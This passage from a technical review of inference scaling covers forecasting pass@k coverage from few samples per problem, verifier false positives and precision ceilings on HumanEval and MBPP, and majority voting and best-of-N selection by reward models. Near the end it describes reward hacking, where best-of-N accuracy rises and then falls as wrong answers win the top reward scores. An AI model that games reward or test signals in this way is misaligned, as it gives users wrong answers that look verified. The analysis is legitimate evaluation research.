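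Some difficulty distributions need a separate group of problems the model can never solve. Kazdan and colleagues tried a version with a lump of probability at p = 0. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2026) studied similar models on the programming benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. Its method estimates the prior from all the tasks together, then updates it with each task's results. The lump was especially informative in a setting where many tasks had p near zero. However, a finite number of failures cannot distinguish p = 0 from a very small p, so the lump's estimated size also depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

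### What M samples per problem can reveal

Tironi and colleagues note that M attempts per task are enough to estimate only the first M moments of the difficulty distribution, where the j-th moment is the average of p^j over problems. At M = 5 this limits a mixture to two components, because three would have eight free parameters. Singh and Singh work out the consequences for forecasts.

The probability of seeing c successes in M samples is the average over problems of C(M, c) p^c (1 − p)^(M−c), where p is a problem's success rate. This expression is a polynomial in p of degree M, so its average depends on the difficulty distribution only through the first M moments. The counts also determine those moments, because the j-th moment is the average of C(c, j)/C(M, j). Drawing M samples from each of an unlimited number of problems would therefore determine only the first M moments of the distribution.

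Coverage at N depends on the average of (1 − p)^N, and therefore on the first N moments of the distribution of p. The counts are enough to estimate these moments if N is at most M, but they give no direct information about moments M + 1 to N if N is larger. Because all the moments must come from a single distribution between 0 and 1, the known ones limit the rest and generally confine coverage to an interval.

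One sample per problem (M = 1) is enough to estimate only the average success rate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH the average is 27%, which the previous section showed is compatible with any coverage from 27% to 96% at N = 10. A second sample per problem makes it possible to estimate the spread of success rates too. Bay and Yearick's estimate of the spread narrows the interval to between 44% and 81%, and the measured coverage, 61%, is near the middle. Coverage is lowest if 56% of the problems are impossible and the rest have p = 0.62, and highest if the model always solves 15% and the rest have p = 0.14. Both hypothetical benchmarks have the same average and spread as the real one, so two samples per problem could not rule either out, however many problems there were.

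This goes further than Walder and Karkhanis's proof that no unbiased estimator exists for N above M. Singh and Singh show that, in general, there is also no biased estimator whose error vanishes as the number of problems grows. Adding problems makes the estimates of the M moments more precise, but estimating further moments requires more samples per problem.

Their result applies to problems drawn at random from a population. For a fixed list of problems, each problem's p is formally identifiable, because the distribution of its count determines p. But a single run gives only one count per problem, which is far from enough to determine that distribution.

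One example compares two populations at M = 64. In the first, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the miss rate is 1/(N + 1), a power law. In the second, p takes only 33 values, chosen by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a method that approximates an integral with a weighted sum. This sum is exact for every polynomial up to degree 65, so the two populations produce identical distributions of counts at M = 64 and identical coverage up to N = 64.

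The hardest problems in the second population have p of about 0.0013, so its miss rate eventually falls exponentially. At N = 1,000 the two miss rates are still close, at 0.10% for the first population and 0.09% for the second. At N = 10,000 the first is 0.01% and the second is about one in 100 million.

Fixing the exponent in advance doesn't remove the ambiguity. Singh and Singh construct another pair with identical counts at M = 64 and the same exponent, but whose miss rates eventually differ fivefold. A further pair has exponents of 1 and 2. A fitted exponent therefore depends partly on the chosen family of distributions.

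Statisticians have studied this problem since Lord's work in 1969, as that of estimating the distribution of biases among many coins from a few tosses (M) of each. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that the first M moments are enough to recover this distribution to within an error of order 1/M, measured by how far, on average, the estimated biases would have to move to match the true ones. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) proves that a maximum-likelihood fit that assumes no particular family of distributions does as well, provided that M is at most of the order of the logarithm of the number of coins. These results are encouraging for describing a benchmark's difficulty in general, but an error of order 1/M is too coarse for forecasting coverage at N when N is far above M, because that coverage depends on how many problems have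 p below about 1/N.

### How wide the interval is on real benchmarks

Singh and Singh calibrated their result on Brown and colleagues' data. They treated the success rates from 10,000 samples as the true values of p, and calculated the counts that an unlimited supply of such problems would give at M = 16 and M = 64. From those counts they computed the full range of possible miss rates at N = 1,000:

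| Benchmark and model | Miss rate at N = 1,000 | Possible range from M = 16 | Possible range from M = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

At M = 16, the top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom on CodeContests and more than 2,600 times the bottom for the larger model on MATH. That MATH range corresponds to coverage between 92.4% and 99.997%. The difference may not matter to a user, but it matters a great deal for estimating how many requests will still get past a safeguard or how many problems will stay unsolved.

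At M = 64, two of the intervals, those for GSM8K and CodeContests, are extremely narrow. On GSM8K, only one of the 127 problems has p below 0.2, and its p is 0.0013. In 64 samples, such a problem has no successes 92% of the time, one success 8% of the time and two 0.3% of the time. Easy problems almost never have counts that low, so with unlimited data the frequencies of the low counts would determine both the p of the hard group and its size. On CodeContests, most of the misses come from 87 problems that the model never solved.

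The interval can also shrink to a single value. If two samples per problem showed no spread in difficulty, every problem would have the same p, and coverage would be known at every N.

No simple summary of difficulty predicts how wide the interval will be. Problems with p between 1/N and 1/M, which M samples usually miss and N samples usually solve, don't reliably signal a wide interval. On GSM8K, all of the misses come from that range, and the interval still closes. Singh and Singh also built five artificial benchmarks with identical hard problems and different easy ones. The relative width of the interval varied by a factor of 28 at M = 16 and by more than 10^16 at M = 64. The easy problems matter because their occasional low counts mix with those of the hard ones.

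The narrow intervals at M = 64 assume that the frequency of every count is known exactly, so they should not reassure anyone with an ordinary benchmark. Singh and Singh needed 120-digit arithmetic to compute them because the ordinary 16 digits were not enough, and a benchmark of 128 problems gives those frequencies to perhaps two digits. The one hard GSM8K problem would most likely appear as a single count of zero, which would not show whether its p was 0.001 or 0.

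They used the same data to check the beta-binomial forecast, with a different convention for problems that were never solved. The raw rate c/M sets their p to exactly zero. Jeffreys smoothing uses (c + 1/2)/(M + 1) instead, so a problem with no success in 10,000 attempts gets a p of about 1/20,000. They fitted the beta-binomial model to the counts that this convention implies at M = 64, and forecast the miss rate at N = 1,000:

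| Benchmark and model | Miss rate, with 95% interval | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68% (67% to 69%) | 72% |

On GSM8K, the forecast is less than 1/85 of the interval's lower bound and about 1/210 of its middle. A single beta distribution that matches 126 fairly easy problems puts almost no probability near zero, where the remaining problem lies. On the other three, the forecast is too high by 1 to 4 percentage points. None of these errors comes from noise in the counts, because Singh and Singh supplied the exact frequencies.

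The GSM8K result is compatible with the good results that Kazdan and colleagues report, because they measured squared error in coverage. On that scale, a forecast of 99.999% is nearly perfect when the true coverage is 99.8%. A forecast meant to predict the remaining failures needs to be tested on the miss rate.

The miss rate also depends on the convention used. On CodeContests at N = 1,000, it is 71% with raw rates and 68% with smoothing. The two differ because 87 of the 140 problems had no success. The beta-binomial forecast looks more accurate with raw rates than with smoothing.

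### A bound from the share of unsolved problems

The full interval is laborious to calculate, but a weaker bound requires only q, the share of problem runs with no success in M samples. Apart from sampling error, q is the average of (1 − p)^M over problems. If X = (1 − p)^M, which lies between 0 and 1, then the chance that N samples all fail is (1 − p)^N = X^(N/M).

When N is at least M, X^(N/M) is no larger than X, so the miss rate at N is at most q. The function x^(N/M) is also convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least q^(N/M). Together,

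q^(N/M) ≤ miss rate at N ≤ q

Suppose 20% of problems remain unsolved after 100 samples each. At N = 200, the share of unsolved problems is between 0.2² = 4% and 20%, so coverage is between 80% and 96%. Coverage stays at 80% if the unsolved problems are impossible for the model and it always solves the others, and reaches 96% if every problem has the same per-sample success probability, about 1.6%.

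Sampling error widens this range. If the 20% comes from 20 of 100 randomly chosen problems, the exact 95% confidence interval for q is 12.7% to 29.2%. Squaring the lower limit and keeping the upper limit gives a miss rate between 1.6% and 29.2%, or coverage between 71% and 98%. Singh and Singh show that this interval has at least 95% confidence for any distribution of difficulty.

The bound weakens quickly as N/M grows. With q = 0.2 and M = 100, the lower limit on the miss rate at N = 1,000 is one in ten million. In simulated evaluations of the smaller Llama model on MATH, with M = 16 and N = 1,000, the typical interval for the miss rate ran from about 10^(−38) to 0.42.

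For modest extrapolation, the rest of the counts should help a lot. Ecologists make a closely related forecast when they predict how many new species a larger sample will contain, where a newly seen species corresponds to a problem solved for the first time. Good and Toulmin's classical estimate for a second sample of equal size is the number of species seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) proves that this estimator's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the best possible for extrapolation up to double the original sample.

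Beyond double the sample, the weight on each term grows with the count, and noise soon swamps the estimate. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) gives estimators that work for a total sample up to about log n times the original size n, and proves that none can go further without extra assumptions. The correspondence between problems and species is not exact, since a problem can have at most M successes, while a species can be seen any number of times. Still, the result suggests that forecasts at N = 2M can rest mostly on the data, while those at N = 100M rest mostly on the assumed distribution.

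### Reporting a parametric forecast

None of this shows that a beta-binomial or power-law forecast is wrong, and Singh and Singh say explicitly that their result does not reject such models. An interval allows for every difficulty distribution that fits the counts, including contrived ones with 33 separate values of p, and real benchmarks may well be smoother. If one family of distributions keeps predicting coverage correctly on benchmarks with thousands of samples per problem, that record is a good reason to use it on the next benchmark. A close fit to the M samples adds little further support.

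So far, forecasts of coverage have been fairly accurate when N is 10 to 20 times M, with errors of a few percentage points, but forecasts of the miss rate have been poor on a benchmark with one isolated hard problem. There is little evidence about how accurate much larger extrapolations are.

Singh and Singh ask evaluators to distinguish direct estimates, possible ranges and model-based forecasts. A report should give the target N, the number of samples per problem and whether that number varied with the results. It should also describe the prompt, the length limit and the scoring method, since changing any of them changes p. Coverage up to M can be reported as a measurement. A forecast beyond M should include the assumed distribution, its accuracy on held-out data and the range consistent with the counts, or at least the bound based on q. It should also explain how problems with no successes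 were treated, since this had a large effect on the CodeContests figure.

An evaluator with 100 samples per problem can partly test the model by fitting it to 10 of each problem's samples and comparing its forecast with measured coverage at N = 100. This checks the assumed distribution where p is around 1/100. But a forecast for N = 1,000 depends on problems with p around 1/1,000, and most of those will have no successes among their 100 samples.

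## Verifiers that accept or reject, and the ceiling they set

Coverage is the accuracy a user would get with a perfect verifier. Real verifiers accept some wrong answers, which limits the accuracy of the selected answers, however many samples the user draws. The limit is easiest to work out for a verifier that only accepts or rejects, such as a set of unit tests.

Suppose the user checks all N candidates for a problem and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. Let a be the chance that a candidate is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate at all:

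a = pT

s = pT + (1 − p)F

An accepted candidate is then correct with probability a/s. The verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, by the same argument as for coverage. Multiplying the two gives

selected accuracy = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and extends it to batches drawn from several models. As N grows, the second factor rises towards 1, so selected accuracy never falls and approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. Submitting the first accepted candidate gives the same accuracy and lets the user stop early. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a limit on N, the first acceptance takes 1/s samples on average.

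With p = 0.1, T = 0.9 and F = 0.05, a is 0.09 and s is 0.135, so the ceiling is 67%. At N = 10, selected accuracy is 51%, against coverage of 65%:

| N | Coverage | Selected accuracy if F = 0 | Selected accuracy if F = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 17.2% | 16.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| 20 | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 67% |

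At small N, the verifier performs almost as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. With a single sample, false positives don't affect accuracy, because the user has no correct answer to submit instead. They lower accuracy only when the verifier accepts both a correct and a wrong candidate from the same batch and the user submits the wrong one. At N = 2, this happens 0.4% of the time. Iyengar shows that the loss is at most N(1 − p)F, the expected number of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. An experiment that stopped at N = 5 would find a loss of about 3 points and accuracy still rising, with little sign of a ceiling at 67%.

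The odds that an accepted candidate is correct, which set the ceiling, are p/(1 − p) multiplied by T/F. Here that is 1 to 9 multiplied by 18, or 2 to 1. Only the ratio of T to F matters, so halving both leaves the ceiling unchanged but roughly doubles the number of samples needed to approach it. This is why *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) recommends favouring precision when there are many candidates. The verifier can then miss some correct answers, provided that the ones it accepts are reliable.

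The difference T − F is less informative. Mukherjee and colleagues write the gap between the ceiling and 100% as (1 − p)(1 − p(T − F)/s), so a verifier with T = F is no better than picking at random. But a verifier with T = 0.85 and F = 0 has a ceiling of 100%, even though its T − F is the same as that of the verifier in the table.

### Hard problems have the lowest ceilings

Because the ceiling depends on p, one verifier sets a different ceiling for each problem. The next table keeps T = 0.9 and F = 0.05 and averages over a benchmark with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty:

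| | Ceiling | Coverage at N = 10 | Selected accuracy at N = 10 | Coverage at N = 1,000 | Selected accuracy at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 95% | 99.9% | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| p = 0.1 | 67% | 65% | 51% | 100% | 67% |
| p = 0.01 | 15% | 10% | 7% | 100% | 15% |
| p = 0.001 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 63% | 2% |
| Average | 45% | 44% | 38% | 91% | 45% |

Going from 10 to 1,000 samples raises average coverage by 47 points and selected accuracy by only 6. At large N, most of the growth in coverage comes from hard problems, where most accepted answers are wrong. On a problem with p = 0.001, the verifier accepts about 55 wrong answers for every correct one.

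A real verifier's false positive rate, F, also varies from problem to problem. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats F as a property of the individual problem, close to 1 where the model tends to make the errors that the verifier misses. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs against the example tests in the problem statements and found that F was zero on most problems but large on a few.

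This variation can raise the average ceiling considerably. Suppose every problem has p = 0.01 and T = 0.9. If F is 0.05 throughout, the ceiling is 15%. If F is 0 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, the ceilings are 100% and 8%, which average to 54%, although the average F has not changed. Putting a pooled F into the formula can therefore give a ceiling that is much too low. On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, the average ceiling also depends on whether the easy problems or the hard ones have the poor tests.

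F also affects how quickly selected accuracy levels off. If F is at least 0.05 on every problem, Iyengar's bound implies that selected accuracy is within 1% of its final value by N = 100. If F is zero or nearly zero on some problems, selected accuracy on those keeps rising as slowly as coverage does. In the example with two halves, selected accuracy is 34% at N = 100 and doesn't reach 54% until N is several hundred.

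### The ceiling on programming benchmarks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; presented at ICLR 2026). They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. The original tests served as the verifier, and far more thorough tests that other researchers wrote later, released as HumanEval+ and MBPP+, determined whether a program was really correct. The study used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, written by models ranging from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o.

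With an unlimited budget, a model's selected accuracy is the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over tasks. This share rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy. For some of the weaker models, it was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so no amount of resampling with these tests would let them match a single attempt from GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile solutions. The formula predicts much of the link between p and the ceiling without that explanation. They had removed the tasks on which the original tests rejected a correct program, so T was 1 and the ceiling was p/(p + (1 − p)F). This ceiling rises with p even if F is the same for every model.

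The estimates leave out tasks on which none of a model's programs passed. Command Light, a small model, had no passing programs on a substantial share of HumanEval+ tasks, even after 1,000 samples per task. Those tasks are presumably hard for the model, so its true ceiling is probably lower than the estimate, which would strengthen the conclusion.

Many of the false positives came from gaps in the tests. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also rounded them down to integers, but it passed because the original tests contained only integers. Stroebl and colleagues found that the link between false positives and model strength came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the link was stronger on these tasks.

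So the ceiling depends on both the model and the tests, and better tests can raise it. With p = 0.1 and T = 0.9, cutting F from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 67% to 91%, and cutting it to 0.005 raises it to 95%. With p = 0.01, reaching 95% requires an F of about 0.0005. For a given ceiling, F has to fall roughly in proportion to p, so a test suite good enough for easy problems may be nearly useless for hard ones. Users also rarely have tests written by people, and the study does not establish how tests written by a language model would compare.

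### When a wrong submission is worse than none

Although selected accuracy never falls as N grows under the formula, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best N was finite and often below ten, because their scoring penalized wrong submissions but not computation. A correct program scored 1, submitting nothing scored 0, and a wrong program lost C points, with C set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8.

On a single problem, this kind of penalty makes the best N either zero or unlimited. An accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s whether it was the first sample or the fiftieth. Submitting it gains a/s − C(1 − a/s) on average, which is positive if a/s is above C/(1 + C). In that case, the user should sample until a candidate passes. Otherwise, the user should not attempt the problem. At C = 4, the threshold for a/s is 80%.

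A finite optimum appears when the user has to choose one N for problems of unknown difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues explain it with a model that has only easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+. Easy tasks make up 58% and have p = 0.87, while hard ones have p = 0.13. The verifier has T = 1 and F = 0.25. A passing program is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. The first sample settles most of the easy tasks, so later acceptances come mainly from hard ones:

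| N | Correct | Wrong | Nothing submitted | Average score, C = 1 | Average score, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 0.47 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 0.46 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 28.0% | 0.6% | 0.43 | −0.41 |

Accuracy keeps rising as N grows, but the best N is 2 when C = 1 and 1 when C = 4. At C = 10, even one attempt loses points on average, so submitting nothing is better.

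In the real data, the best N at C = 4 was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. The results were less uniform when C was low. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with N, while for the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly and the best N was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also don't say what C is in practice, and it presumably differs greatly between a throwaway script and security software.

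Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution, and had human experts recheck a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of those that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the solutions also rejected more as attempts rose, but one rejected only about half as many as the experts, and the other about a quarter.

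The low optimum also depends on the rule of submitting the first program that passes, which ignores how many others would have passed. In the model with easy and hard tasks, about nine of ten samples pass on an easy task and three or four on a hard one. A user who draws ten samples and submits a passing program only if at least seven pass scores about 0.53 at C = 1 and 0.45 at C = 4, both better than any score in the table. Real tasks don't divide so neatly, so the gain would probably be smaller. But a large N can be worthwhile if the user is willing to abstain.

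### False positives from stronger models

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have higher false positive rates, defined as the share of passing programs that are wrong (one minus precision). F, the share of wrong programs that pass, is higher for stronger models. Iyengar's October 2026 analysis used their released samples to calculate F for 17 models on HumanEval. F rose almost in step with single-attempt accuracy, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The ten models with MBPP data showed the same trend.

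Both findings can be true because the two rates have different denominators. The next table uses Iyengar's lowest and highest values of F and invented success rates of 10% and 90%:

| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all of which pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong but pass | 13.5 (F = 1.5%) | 31 (F = 31%) |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

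The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass as the weaker model's, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

Language models acting as judges also miss a larger share of a strong model's errors than of a weak model's. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot, while strong models tended to stay consistent with an early mistake.

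Verification can therefore help a weaker model more than a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap fell to 2.5 points. Over whole datasets, the gap between a weak and a strong model usually shrank by 30% to 50%. This result qualifies Stroebl and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't contradict it, since they claimed only that some weak models can't match a sufficiently strong one.

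For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar traces part of the effect to where the threshold is set. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from Llama 3.1 8B. When Iyengar adjusted the threshold separately for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about what chance would give. The reward models had apparently given higher scores to the larger model's answers, both right and wrong, so the fixed threshold was too lenient for it. The comparison covers only two models from one family on one benchmark. The same adjustment can't be made to a test suite that only passes or fails a program, because it has no threshold.

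In either case, T and F measured on one generator may not hold for another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring false positives on the generator's own errors, because a verifier may catch artificial mistakes but miss the ones the generator tends to make. Checking each candidate several times doesn't solve this if the verifier makes the same mistake each time.

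### Faults in the selector and faults in the grader

An experiment on best-of-N sampling uses a selector to choose an answer and a grader to decide whether that answer counts as correct. If the selector accepts wrong programs, users receive more wrong programs. If it rejects correct ones, T falls, which mostly means that more samples are needed. A faulty grader doesn't change which programs are submitted, but it makes the reported accuracy wrong.

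When the same tests both select and grade programs, false positives go undetected because every program that passes counts as correct. The reported success rate is then 1 − (1 − s)^N. In the example with p = 0.1, this is 77% at N = 10, although true coverage is 65% and selected accuracy is 51%. An impossible problem with F = 0.05 would count as solved 40% of the time at N = 10 and 99% at N = 100. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would not have seen the gaps they measured if they had also used the original tests for grading.

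The coverage figures for SWE-bench Lite and CodeContests in an earlier section relied on tests to grade the programs, and both sets of tests have faults. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems have tests that can give inconsistent results on the same program. Some of these tests occasionally fail even the reference solution. On two problems, the result can depend on the order in which Python lists the members of a set, which can change between runs. With 250 attempts, a lucky pass becomes quite likely. However, coverage was similar when the experimenters left out the problems with inconsistent tests.

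By contrast, the CodeContests tests reject some solutions that the dataset lists as correct. This happens on 35 of the 122 test problems with listed Python 3 solutions. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use invalid inputs, such as zero where the problem statement specifies a positive integer. A correct program may therefore count as a failure, and extra attempts help partly by giving the model more chances to print the output the tests accept.

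Even the thorough tests used by Stroebl and colleagues had faults. On 28 MBPP+ tasks, these tests rejected every program that had passed the original tests, mainly because the code for comparing outputs failed on very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues removed those tasks, which would have made the models' ceilings look too low. Some of the remaining false positives are debatable because the instructions often don't cover unusual inputs. For example, one function raised an error when given an empty list, but the tests expected it to return an empty list.

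In mathematics, a grader that checks only the final answer can make a selector look worse than it is, because some of the correct answers the selector seems to miss come from faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled solutions to 90 AIME competition problems and used a reward model to choose among them. Under automatic grading, coverage was far higher than the accuracy of the chosen solutions. The difference was much smaller when human annotators also checked the reasoning, because many of the solutions that had counted toward coverage reached the right answer through faulty steps.

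## Choosing the highest-scored or the most common answer

When there are no tests to run, a user can return the answer that a reward model scores highest or, if the final answers are short, the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. With either method, selected accuracy on a problem can fall as N grows, whereas with the accept-or-reject verifiers of the previous section it has a ceiling but never falls.

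### The limit of majority voting

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so with enough samples the vote returns the model's most common answer every time. Bay and Yearick conclude that majority voting's accuracy on a benchmark converges to the share of problems whose most common answer is correct.

The correct answer can win with far less than half of the votes. Suppose p = 0.4 and the wrong samples are spread evenly over six different answers. Each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes, so the correct one wins almost every large vote. If all the wrong samples agree, however, accuracy falls from 40% with one sample to 32% with five, 25% with eleven and about 2% with 101, even though coverage is already above 99% at N = 11.

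Choosing the most common answer reliably takes many samples when the top two answers are almost equally likely. If the model gives the correct answer 32% of the time and the most common wrong answer 28% of the time, the correct answer's lead after N samples averages 0.04N, with a standard deviation of about 0.77√N. The correct answer needs about 1,000 samples to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

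Bay and Yearick measured the limit of voting on released samples. On GSM8K, voting levelled off at 87% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, although coverage reached 100%. On 500 MATH problems, a one-billion-parameter model reached 88% coverage at N = 256, but voting levelled off at 45% by about N = 64. Only 20% of those problems had a per-sample success rate p above one half. More than half of the successful votes therefore came from problems on which most samples were wrong, but the wrong answers were split enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

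Brown and colleagues compared voting with two methods that use a reward model. One returned the highest-scored answer and the other weighted each vote by its score. The first version of their paper gives these results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH:

| | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Selected accuracy, for the method that gained most | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Selection factor | 49% | 42% |

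Coverage rose by about 20 of the 128 problems, but the number answered correctly after selection rose by only about one. The newly covered problems mostly have p below 1/100, so their correct answers are unlikely to win a vote. Selection by score succeeds on these problems only if the reward model ranks a correct answer above thousands of wrong ones. The reward model used, ArmoRM, dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of what a current one could do, though the limit on voting doesn't depend on the reward model.

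### Problems on which voting makes things worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers accuracy. The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and compared a single answer with a vote over 64:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowers accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
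| Average accuracy with one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy with 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised the average, because the gains on the other questions were larger. At large N, if a question's most common answer is wrong, voting reduces accuracy from p, the accuracy of a single answer, to zero, a loss of less than 50 points. If the most common answer is right, accuracy rises by 1 − p, which can be as much as 75 points with four options. The improvement in the average was not very robust, though. Qwen's average stayed at 31.8% on the 151 questions that Bahuguna had reserved for confirming the result.

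To limit voting to the questions where it helps, Bahuguna drew eight answers first, stopped if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over 64. This used 63% of the full vote's samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama, with accuracy within 0.2 points of the full vote. Agreement was a poor guide to correctness. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

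Both of these models answer without an extended reasoning phase. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by turning the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. With thinking on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors are harder for the correct answer to outvote, but thinking also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average.

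These two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by measures of the model's confidence, such as the probability it assigned to its answer. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so their accuracy could differ only slightly.

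### A contest between the best scores

Unlike a vote, a reward model can select an answer that appears in only one sample. Best-of-N succeeds exactly when the highest-scored correct answer outscores the highest-scored wrong one.

At N = 2 the calculation is short. Both candidates are correct with probability p², and selection then always succeeds. One is correct and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p). Let A be the chance that a randomly drawn correct candidate outscores a randomly drawn wrong one. Then

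selected accuracy at N = 2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)A

The second sample changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where p is the accuracy of a single sample, so it helps if A is above one half and hurts if A is below. With p = 0.1 and A = 0.8, accuracy rises from 10% to 15.4%, compared with coverage of 19%.

A equals the area under the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate T against the false positive rate F as the acceptance threshold varies. The area summarises the whole curve, but at large N only the high-threshold end matters, because the winning score is then among the highest the reward model gives.

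Choosing the highest-scored answer is like applying a very strict threshold. As in the previous section, the odds that an answer clearing the threshold is correct are p/(1 − p) times T/F. If T/F grows without limit as the threshold rises, selected accuracy approaches 100%. If it falls to zero, so does accuracy, even though coverage approaches 100%. If it settles at a constant, accuracy levels off in between.

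Yano and colleagues reach the same three outcomes through extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. They combine the two extreme outcomes with the direction of the first step, from N = 1 to N = 2, which gives four patterns for a single problem:

| | Correct answers dominate the top scores | Wrong answers dominate the top scores |
|---|---|---|
| A above one half | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0 |
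| A below one half | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0 |

Yano and colleagues call this rise and subsequent fall "reward hacking." Two reward models with the same A can end at opposite extremes, so a good result at small N does not rule out a decline at larger N. A later section covers how well results at small N can predict those at larger N.

### When scores follow a normal distribution

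Suppose that the scores of correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. A is then above one half whenever μ_c is above μ_w. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is close to

μ + σ√(2 log N)

where log is the natural logarithm. As N grows, the second term outgrows any difference in means, so the group with the wider spread wins in the end. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread.

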